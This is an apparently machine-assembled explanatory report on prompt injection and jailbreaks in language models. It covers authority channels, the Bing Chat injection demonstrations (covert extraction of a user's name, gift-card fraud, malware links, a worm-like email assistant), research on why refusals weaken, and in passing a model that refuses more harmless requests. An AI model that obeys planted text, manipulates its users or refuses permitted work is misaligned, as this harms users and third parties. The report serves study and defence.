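# Harmful outputs of language models and how prompt injection draws them out

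## What do prompt injection and jailbreaking mean?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. Developers use such models to build chatbots, search assistants, email tools and coding tools, any of which can produce harmful output, meaning text, code or an action that damages the user, a third party or the public. For example, a model may state a falsehood about a living person, write abuse, or supply malware. The companies that make the models train them to avoid such outputs and add further rules for each product. One way around those rules is prompt injection, in which text that someone adds to the model's input overrides the instructions of the people entitled to give them. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its safety rules by any method. Writers on security often treat the two terms as synonyms, so a figure for "prompt injection"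 can mean different things depending on who measured it.

### How a model receives its input

The user's message is only part of what a language model reads. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the whole input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, contains the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, such as the tone to keep and the topics to avoid. The user's message is u. The data, d, is everything else: documents, web pages, tool results, messages from other AI systems, and notes from earlier sessions. A model that works as its developers intend follows the instructions in s and u and treats d only as information. If a user asks for a summary of a letter that requests a reply by Friday, the model should mention the deadline in the summary but not send a reply.

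Damianakis and Psounis also used several vendors' documents to rank the channels by how much authority each has. Their ranking is a summary and has no official standing. Vendors disagree, for instance, about how much weight a model's earlier replies deserve.

| Authority | Channels |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The hard rules and safety training of the company that trained the model |
| Full | The platform provider's own instructions |
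| High | The developer's system prompt and most descriptions of tools |
| Medium | The user's message and settings |
| Low or none | The model's earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, text quoted inside a user's message |

Text from a lower channel must not, by default, override an instruction from a higher one, however official it sounds. This rule is hard to enforce because the channels are a convention. Before the model runs, software joins the text from all the channels into one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less), and the model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence. Developers mark the boundaries between channels, but the markers are tokens too. Damianakis and Psounis describe a class of injections that format low-authority text to look like the system prompt.

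Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no inherent line between data and instructions. Prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as completely.

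Many products also use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and add those passages to the input before the model answers. In *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a harmless accident with such a system. Somebody had loaded the documentation for one of Willison's programs into a demonstration chatbot. When a user asked it the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The release notes contained a sample command that told a model to pretend to be one. The search always returned the most similar passages it could find, and apparently nothing else in the documentation was closer to the meaning of life, so the system added the sample command to the input and the model followed it.

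### Safety training, refusals, filters and agents

Language models learn from enormous collections of internet text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) traces part of their tendency to make up facts and reproduce hate speech and stereotypes to this text. Developers respond mainly with safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. One result is refusal, in which the model declines to carry out a request in its input.

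A filter is a separate program that screens what enters or leaves a model. The security nonprofit OWASP keeps a widely used list of risks in AI applications. Its first entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, recommends screening both inputs and outputs, with methods that range from checks for particular strings to filters that respond to meaning.

Developers write some safety rules into the system prompt as ordinary text instead of training the model to follow them. Willison contrasts Meta's Llama 2, which resisted harmful requests even without a system prompt, with ChatGPT's 2023 image feature, which relied on restrictions in the prompt. Text that overrides a system prompt can disable the rules written there, but trained rules should in principle still apply.

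An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send email, run code or browse. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can take harmful actions, such as retrieving passwords or moving money, as well as produce harmful text, and that these actions may happen before a human reviewer can step in.

### Direct and indirect injection

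In a direct injection, the user types text that overrides the model's instructions. For example, a translation app might paste the user's text below a single instruction to translate whatever follows into French. If the user enters a request for a pirate poem, the model may well write the poem instead of translating the request.

In an indirect injection, a third party places the injected text in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives a benign example. The owner of a web page adds a sentence in white letters on a white background, telling any language model to reply only in emojis. A visitor who can't see the sentence asks a browser assistant about the page. The assistant's software copies the page's text, including the hidden sentence, into the model's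 input, and the model answers in emojis. The visitor has no way of knowing where the instruction came from.

In direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. The user has some authority, but not enough to do this. Indirect injection comes from an outsider who has no authority and is working against the user. Some cases fall between the two. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which an attacker's website adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes the result into ChatGPT, so the outsider's instruction arrives in the user's own message. An injection also doesn't need an attacker. OWASP describes an employer who puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify AI-written applications, and an applicant who unknowingly triggers it by asking a model to polish a résumé.

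Damianakis and Psounis give the attacker's problem a mathematical form. The attacker chooses a text x of k tokens from the model's vocabulary V, inserts it into the user's message or the data, and wants the response R to meet an objective O. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether it does. Because models generate text with some randomness, the same x can work once and fail the next time, so the attacker looks for

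$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}],$$

the highest probability of success that any text of that length can reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of only 50, there are about 10²⁵⁰ candidates. Nobody can try them all. An experiment tries some and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced what the attacker wanted, and an attacker who searches longer may find something better. A low rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

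### Where the idea came from

Several people found the flaw independently. Preamble, an AI safety company, reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) later acknowledged that this use of the term predated his own. The attack became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence inside a text overrode the instruction to translate it, and Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. Within days Twitter users had made a recruitment startup's bot announce that it would overthrow the president if he did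 not support remote work. That November Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested GPT-3 with 35 application prompts. They tried goal hijacking, which makes the model print a string of the attacker's choice, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its system prompt. Hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 23.6%. Hijacking worked 70% of the time with a harmless target string, against 49.3% and 58.6% with two hostile ones, so the content of the request already made some difference. Until then the attacker was nearly always the user. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues extended the attack to text that third parties plant where a model will retrieve it, demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems, and described threats ranging from data theft to disinformation.

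### The dispute over the terms

In a March post, Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has concatenated (joined) trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from somewhere else. He defines jailbreaking as subverting the safety features built into the model itself.

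Willison's reason is that a company that buys an "injection detector" trained on jailbreaks may get a product that catches a disguised request for a napalm recipe but misses an email telling an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. Nothing in that email is offensive, and the harm comes from who wrote it and what the assistant can do. Willison (2025) concedes in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that the name itself has not helped, because people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that "prompt injection" meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

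Willison also argued that jailbreaks matter less, because the usual result is an embarrassing screenshot. This claim has held up less well than the rest of his argument, because the possible results of a jailbreak depend on what the model can do, and models can do far more now than in early 2024.

OWASP classes jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection". It defines prompt injection by its effect, as any prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes prompts that defeat safety training. A single heading for all hostile input is sensible in a checklist for people who have to secure a product. Yet in the same entry, OWASP makes a distinction close to Willison's when it says that developers can build safeguards against injection into system prompts and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety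 mechanisms.

Rossi and colleagues also use the term "prompt injection" broadly because of where they found their material. Peer-reviewed research was scarce in 2023, so they relied heavily on forums and websites where users traded tricks and used "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" almost interchangeably. Most of the direct injections they found were meant to get around content restrictions. Their opening example is a sentimental role-play about a grandmother, which got ChatGPT to give instructions it had just refused to give. Damianakis and Psounis, by contrast, classify a similar trick as a jailbreak but not an injection when someone sends it to a model with no system prompt, because there is no instruction to override.

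Sander Schulhoff, who runs a competition in attacking models, used to count jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He explains in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that he had found no agreed definitions when he wrote up the contest, and that an online discussion with Willison and others later persuaded him to separate the two. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes the terms as "often conflated". It separates them by the adversary's goal, which is prohibited content in a jailbreak and a hijacked task or stolen data in an injection. This distinction works for typical cases, but it leaves no obvious place for an injection meant to produce prohibited content.

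Damianakis and Psounis handle that case better because they define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how the attack works, so an attack can be either or both. This report uses their definitions. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, while coaxing forbidden instructions out of a bare model is only a jailbreak. This report is about attacks that are both, such as when a user overrides a system prompt to get abuse that it prohibits, or when a stranger's hidden text leads an assistant to write malware.

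The overlap between prompt injection and forbidden content has no sharp boundary. An injected sentence that makes an assistant misreport a document draws out a harmful output, though few people would call a wrong summary forbidden content. Research on the overlap is also harder to find than research on either topic alone. Damianakis and Psounis left dedicated collections of harmful requests out of their corpus of 444,498 attack instructions because those requests come with no system prompt or developer's rules to override. The choice follows from their definition, but it also means that evidence about forbidden content and evidence about injection tend to come from separate experiments.

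## Which harmful outputs are on record, and whom do they harm?

Six kinds of harmful output recur in research on language models: inaccurate statements, offensive text, bias, malware, exploit identification, and phishing messages and sites. Some harm the person using the model, some harm people who have never used one, and several can do either, depending on who wanted the output.

An inaccurate statement is a false or misleading claim that a model presents as true. It may be a hallucination, which the model produces by accident, or disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose. Greshake and colleagues describe two early cases in which ChatGPT wrongly named a law professor among scholars accused of sexual harassment and wrongly claimed that an Australian mayor had been in prison.

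Offensive text is abuse, threats or demeaning language directed at a person or group. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, separates explicit abuse such as slurs from implicit hostility, which uses sarcasm, euphemism or metaphor and is harder to detect. Bias is a systematic skew in how a model describes or treats different groups or points of view. A single biased answer can look unremarkable, so the skew may appear only when someone compares many answers.

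Malware is software that damages a computer, steals from it or gives an outsider control of it. A model can write malware or lead a user to download somebody else's. Exploit identification means finding a flaw in a program and working out how an attacker could use it. Defenders do the same work to repair the flaw, so the same answer can help either a defender or an attacker. A phishing message is made to look as if it came from a trusted sender, in order to get passwords, money or access from the reader. A phishing site has the same purpose and often copies a real login page.

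### Three origins

A model can produce harmful output without an attacker. Most inaccurate statements and bias arise this way, as does some offensive text. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) call these direct output harms in *LLM Harms*, and their examples include stereotypes, toxic text, invented facts and confident mistakes. The person harmed may be the user who believes the answer or someone the answer describes, as with the professor and the mayor.

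Malware, exploits, phishing messages and abuse more often begin with a user who asks for them. In *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) tested such requests on ChatGPT running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. ChatGPT refused to write code demonstrating a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, but wrote code to test for the flaw when they said they were doing authorised testing. They also asked for an email telling employees about a pay rise, with a spreadsheet attached and a line asking them to enable macros, the small programs that such a file can contain. ChatGPT wrote this phishing email at the first request. The victims would be the employees and the owners of the flawed software, who take no part in the conversation.

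The remaining cases are indirect injections, in which a third party plants text that makes the model produce output that harms its own user. The user asks for something innocent, such as a summary, and receives a false claim, a slanted answer or a dangerous link. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists this attacker separately from the person who types prompts.

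Developers test for these origins separately. For example, one system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) from the AI company Anthropic has sections on bias and honesty, on harmful requests and the malicious use of agents, and on prompt injection. A web page that makes an assistant give false or biased answers would fall under both the first and the last of these sections.

### What planted text did to Bing Chat

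Most of the early evidence for the third origin comes from Greshake and colleagues. They hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computer and let Bing Chat read the pages through the sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also built mock applications on OpenAI's models for tasks such as sending email, and they planted nothing on the public web. They sorted the dangers into six classes: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability.

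Information gathering means extracting private data. In one session the researchers played a journalist, and the planted text instructed the chatbot to persuade the user without raising suspicion. The chatbot asked about the next day's plans, then about the user's work, and then whether the user wrote under a real name. After getting a name, it offered a link with a code supposedly made from that name. In the fraud demonstration, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify an account to claim it. It added, without being instructed to, that the offer would soon expire. For malware, the planted text instructed Bing Chat only to get the user to follow a link, and Bing Chat described the link as an urgent security update for the browser. A mock email assistant forwarded the injected message to contacts in the user's address book, much as a computer worm spreads.

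Intrusion means lasting control over a model or the systems around it. One mock application fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, and another picked up the injection again from its saved notes after a reset. Some attacks on availability made Bing Chat spend so long on hidden tasks that it often timed out. Other attacks garbled its search terms, and it then sometimes invented an answer and cited irrelevant results to support it.

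The manipulated content class covers inaccurate statements and bias. Bing Chat gave false summaries of search results and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In another test, the researchers planted text that described a conservative or a liberal user, with an instruction to agree with that person. The chatbot's answers leaned the same way on political subjects that the text hadn't mentioned. When the researchers told it to avoid *The New York Times*, it also argued that the newspaper had lost its credibility, citing an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification mark.

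Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, so these sessions show what was possible in 2023 but not how often the attacks would succeed. They report that the attacks took little skill and that the planted texts often worked on the first attempt. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but followed jailbreaks planted in a web page. Instructions hidden in a software package could influence the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but they had considerably less effect in larger programs. The six classes have no heading for abuse or exploit identification. The researchers thought automated defamation was plausible but published no example because the subject was sensitive.

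### How the main classifications differ

Derner and colleagues sort attacks by target (the user, the model or a third party) and by which of three standard security properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. Eavesdropping on a chat, for instance, attacks the user's confidentiality.

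This scheme fits well with the way security teams already work, but it separates injection from most of its results. It lists prompt injection as an attack on the model's integrity, and disinformation, offensive text, phishing and malicious code as attacks on third parties. Yet in the researchers' own example of injection, a role-play led ChatGPT to pass on rumours about a real politician's private life, which harmed the politician more than the model.

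The attacks on users in this scheme also assume that someone is intercepting traffic between the user and the model or running a fake service. To illustrate such tampering, the researchers put an instruction to answer wrongly before an ordinary question, and ChatGPT named Lisbon as the capital of Spain. A planted web page can have the same effect without interception, but the scheme has no separate category for that kind of attack. It also has no category for bias, which the researchers treat as part of the existing literature on ethics and society.

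*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a standard test), developed by the industry association MLCommons, that sorts responses by content into twelve hazards. Three are violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes. The other nine are hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, pornographic content, the sexual exploitation of children, self-harm (including suicide), weapons that kill indiscriminately, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, representing malicious or vulnerable users. A vulnerable user, such as a person seeking encouragement to self-harm, is also the likely victim.

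AILuminate's definitions are precise enough for a judge to apply, so it is easy to see what they leave out. AILuminate groups fraud and hacking with theft and drug offences under nonviolent crimes, so readers can learn little about phishing or malware in particular from the grade for that hazard. Text that demeans people for their profession or politics does not count as hate. A statement counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Under specialised advice, judges check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy, so a wrong answer about a medicine can pass if it includes advice to consult a doctor.

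Every test consists of one prompt and one response, with no planted document. MLCommons says it left out bias because of this format, since it believes bias takes a longer context or repeated interactions to appear. It has since drafted a jailbreak benchmark that measures how far a system's safety falls under attack. This benchmark comes closer to covering cases where injection produces forbidden content, but it keeps the same twelve hazards and therefore the same gaps.

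Chen and colleagues reviewed 200 studies and sorted harms into five groups: harms that arise before deployment, such as the energy used in training; direct outputs; misuse; effects on society; and failures in particular fields such as medicine. Their scheme is the broadest of the four and the only one that fully covers both accidental errors and deliberate misuse. It classes falsehood, toxicity and bias as direct outputs, fraud as misuse, and prompt injection as a security attack within misuse. A false summary caused by planted text therefore fits under both direct outputs and misuse, but the scheme doesn't link the two. Malware and exploit identification have no heading of their own.

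More recent work has not produced a common vocabulary. Damianakis and Psounis count more than twenty public datasets that describe injection in incompatible terms. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) proposes nine dimensions, including whether the injected text sits in a trusted source, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it disrupts the user's task or preserves it. These dimensions help show which attacks a defence covers, but they describe the attack and its setting, so an undisclosed advertisement and a dangerous medical error could be classified the same way.

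### Which outputs meet a refusal

The effect of prompt injection depends on whether the model would otherwise have refused. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence of threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities, in which a model's abilities create a threat such as phishing, developers respond with safety training and filters, and jailbreaks and injections bring the threat back by getting around those measures. This account fits malware better than false or biased answers, which the model often would not have refused to give, so injection mainly lets an outsider choose the error.

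| Output | Who asks | Who is harmed | Does a model normally refuse? | What injection adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate statements | Often nobody; sometimes a user or outsider who wants to deceive | The user who relies on them; the people they describe | Rarely, because the question is usually ordinary | An outsider chooses the falsehood, and a trusted assistant delivers it |
| Offensive text | Usually a user; sometimes nobody | The people it targets | Usually, if the request is open | A way around the product's rules and the model's training |
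| Bias | Usually nobody; sometimes an outsider with an agenda | Misrepresented groups; users who receive slanted answers | Rarely, because the skew is in the answer | A slant of the attacker's choice, even on subjects the attacker never named |
| Malware | A user who wants the code; an outsider who wants victims to run it | Whoever runs it | Usually, if the purpose is plain | Code the model would have refused to write, or a harmful link in an ordinary answer |
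| Exploit identification | Attackers and defenders alike | Owners and users of the flawed software | It depends on the apparent purpose and the developer's policy | A way around the limits on help for attackers |
| Phishing messages and sites | A user who wants to send them; an outsider who wants to deceive the user | The recipients, or the user | Often, if the deceit is explicit | The assistant itself delivers the scam to its user |

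Developers' own tests support the distinction between open and less obvious requests. In 2025 OpenAI found that its ChatGPT agent gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of hate prompts, while 80.3% of its answers to a harder set covering harassment and threats were safe. Refusals of cyberattack requests have since become more robust. OpenAI reports that in tests using jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stricter refusals can also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

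Part of this protection comes from the system prompt, and that part is the most exposed to injection. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better in the company's chat product, where the system prompt contains safety instructions.

Refusals also depend on how a request looks. The Log4j request was refused until the researchers gave a respectable purpose for it, and the phishing email drew no refusal because it resembled routine office work. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) describes the same problem with requests for malicious code, which people can present as debugging, teaching material or security research. OpenAI has tried to reduce this dependence on appearances with "safe completions", a training method introduced with GPT-5 that focuses on making the answer safe rather than on whether to refuse the request. OpenAI reports the clearest safety gains on requests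 with both good and bad uses. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger lies in the wider context rather than in an explicit request.

A wrong summary is harder to catch. For example, a user might ask a model to summarise a drug report that contains a hidden instruction to leave out the side effects. Neither task involves a forbidden subject, and the summary contains no slur, malicious code or suspicious link, so safety training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests doesn't help here. The model may still ignore the hidden instruction because a document has no authority to give orders, but that is a different ability from refusing harmful requests.

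To recognise the harm, a judge has to compare the output with what the user should have received. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for injections that stay close to the user's task, gives its judge the harmless task, its proper answer and the answer that the attacker wants in its instructions. The harms that count include false, suppressed or misleading information and distorted recommendations, but a difference from the proper answer is not enough by itself. A filter in a working product has no proper answer to compare with. Greshake and colleagues considered using a second model as a moderator and expected it to catch some scams but to miss disinformation unless it checked the answer against the sources. Those sources would include the planted text, which could then mislead the moderator as well.

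## Why does injected text weaken a model's refusals?

A refusal is a continuation of the input, like any other answer. Safety training makes refusal likely when the input looks like a harmful request, but added text can make a different answer more likely. Researchers have suggested several reasons why this happens so easily. Models may be bad at telling where each part of the input came from. Developers mostly use direct requests from users to teach refusal, so the training may not fully carry over to documents and tool results. Helpfulness can outweigh caution, some harmful instructions look innocent, and filters may check the wrong text. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and some of the most useful comes from experiments with no attacker.

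### Two early explanations

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. A prompt can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or writing an odd continuation. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model's original training. The model therefore understands some kinds of input, such as text in an unusual encoding, that it never learned to refuse.

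The researchers tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Attacks designed around them drew on-topic answers to all 32 requests in a set based on the developers' own safety tests, and to more than 96% of requests overall. This shows that the ideas help in designing attacks, but not that they explain why the attacks work. The control experiments are better evidence for the explanation, because in both of them extra text alone was not enough. One attack included a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply in a way that made a refusal an unlikely continuation. When the researchers asked for a plain greeting instead, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack restricted the wording of the reply, and reversing the restrictions removed the effect on every prompt.

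Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because competing objectives come from the training goals themselves and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training has to cover. Later work has mostly kept their two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as the prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for failure are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks as a failure of invariance, meaning the response changes with the wording of a request although the harmful intent stays the same.

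A more specific account came from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with the base models that developers had started from. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each position k in the answer:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

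Here π is a model's probabilities for the next token, and y with the subscript <k is the part of the answer already written. The quantity is zero when both models give the same probabilities. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers.

The first few words of a model's answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. When Qi and colleagues started the answers of the base model Llama-2-7B with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, without any safety training. When they started safety-trained models' answers with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share rose from near zero to more than 50%. The researchers traced this to training. People who write example answers seldom write a harmful beginning followed by a refusal, and in reinforcement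 learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

If this account is right, injected text only has to make the model more likely to open with something other than a refusal, such as the usual start of a summary or translation. It doesn't have to overcome the model's safety training at every step. However, Qi and colleagues did not test retrieval, and their base models are now old. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a newer base model, Olmo-3-7B-Base, refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts without any added cue. At least some refusal behaviour can therefore exist before the safety training that usually gets credit for it.

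### Whose text is it?

Tags, the markers between channels, should indicate to a model how much authority each passage has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on them. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its reply. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

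The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening and found that the style of the text influenced the result far more than its label did. With correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. They found the same pattern in 200 real conversations with each of four models. When they labelled text written in a user's style as tool output, the probe still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

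A probe can detect a pattern that has no influence on a model's behaviour, so Ye and colleagues also ran attacks. They took 313 harmful requests that six OpenAI models nearly always refused and added text that imitated the model's own reasoning. In their comparison of writing styles, these attacks succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they reworded the added text to keep its argument and remove the imitation. A nonsensical justification worked about as well as a plausible one, which suggests that the argument's merits did not affect whether the models complied.

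The researchers also tested indirect injection by planting the same command, to send a private file to an outsider, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when its internal activity represented the command as least like a user's message, and 70% when most like one.

This makes confusion about the source of text the best supported of the proposed causes. The researchers changed the suspected cause, saw the behaviour change with it, and could predict the result before the model wrote anything. However, they probed only four open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. Several models also ignored almost all ordinary planted commands, which succeeded 0% to 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues think those models had memorised familiar attacks and still could not identify the source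 of the text. That would explain why unfamiliar attacks get through, but the low rates show that training can make a difference even when a model represents the source badly.

### From chat to documents and tools

If safety training covers mainly direct requests, refusals should weaken when a model answers from documents, even ones nobody has tampered with. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested this on eleven models in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia passages that a search engine ranked as most relevant. They used another model, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with the passages, and the share changed markedly for eight of the eleven models.

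The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia had supplied the harmful information. An and colleagues checked this by having two models judge the passages, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges found a harmful answer in at least one passage. By this standard 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions that came with safe sets and 31.5% of those that came with unsafe ones. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set occurred gives the overall figure:

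$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 9.2\%$$

An unsafe passage was far more dangerous than a safe one, but unsafe passages were rare, and more than four fifths of the model's unsafe answers came with safe passages. The effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe passages | With unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
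| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Gemma-7B looks safe here because it is bad at finding answers in the passages. It refused 22.2% of a separate set of harmless questions, often because it missed an answer that was there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave few unsafe answers, but this explanation doesn't apply to it, since it was the most accurate of the eleven models on the harmless questions.

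An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe passages, and found two patterns. Some models repurposed information from the passages, as when a passage about police use of GPS trackers became advice on evading pursuit. Others added harmful details from their own training, despite instructions to use only the passages. The researchers suspected that a relevant document makes a question look acceptable, and that the instruction to combine information from sources doesn't resemble the situations in safety training, but they left the mechanism to future work.

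Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, examined the role of the documents more closely. They replaced the search engine, whose choices the earlier experiment had not controlled, with documents they supplied. Their 346 harmful questions all had answers in Wikipedia. They asked five open models every question without documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three judge models flagged it.

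Documents containing the answer made all five models more harmful. On-topic documents without the answer had a much smaller effect. With these, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B had rates of harm about equal to or below their normal rates, Phi-4-14B's rose slightly, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly worse. In one case, Qwen generated a statement that the documents lacked the information, then gave a harmful answer anyway. Every model was safest with random documents.

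These results narrow the earlier finding. Safe documents can make a cautious model answer harmful questions, but the effect depends on the model. Part of the difference may come from how each study defined a safe document. An and colleagues called a passage harmful only if two judges agreed, so some of their safe passages may have contained useful parts of an answer, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately removed the known answer. The studies also used different models, judges and questions, and the newer one excluded legal, medical and other specialised advice, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

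The random documents also count against the theory that long inputs weaken refusals because they fall outside the range covered by safety training. An and colleagues had found that models tended to give more unsafe answers when given more passages, but those passages were all relevant to the question. Random text of similar form had no such effect. Some of the apparent safety with random text came from models saying that the documents did not contain the answer, rather than refusing because the request was harmful. A model that stops for lack of information may well answer once an attacker supplies that information.

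*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) also found that relevance was decisive. The researchers gave eight open models harmful requests together with unaltered web pages, and scored the answers from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 when the model fetched a relevant page, and 1.72 when the page was off-topic. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average to 2.25. For example, a page about evacuating a building in an emergency led Qwen2.5-14B to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words, the refusals returned.

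Nawal and colleagues and RAG-Safety-Bench both tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their results for these models agree quite well. Pages of warnings made Qwen2.5-7B much more compliant but had no reliable effect on the other two. The warnings also had little effect on the closed models GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose by less than 0.1 points, while the scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. A relevant page probably makes the vulnerable models more compliant by bringing up knowledge they already have but would normally withhold.

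Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, had gone further and concluded that the loss of safety was largely independent of what a model retrieved. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of the time on its own, 68% with access to Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. But their comparisons varied how deeply and accurately the system searched, so the documents would usually still have been about the subject of the request. The experiments with random and off-topic documents test the claim more directly, and they contradict its broad version.

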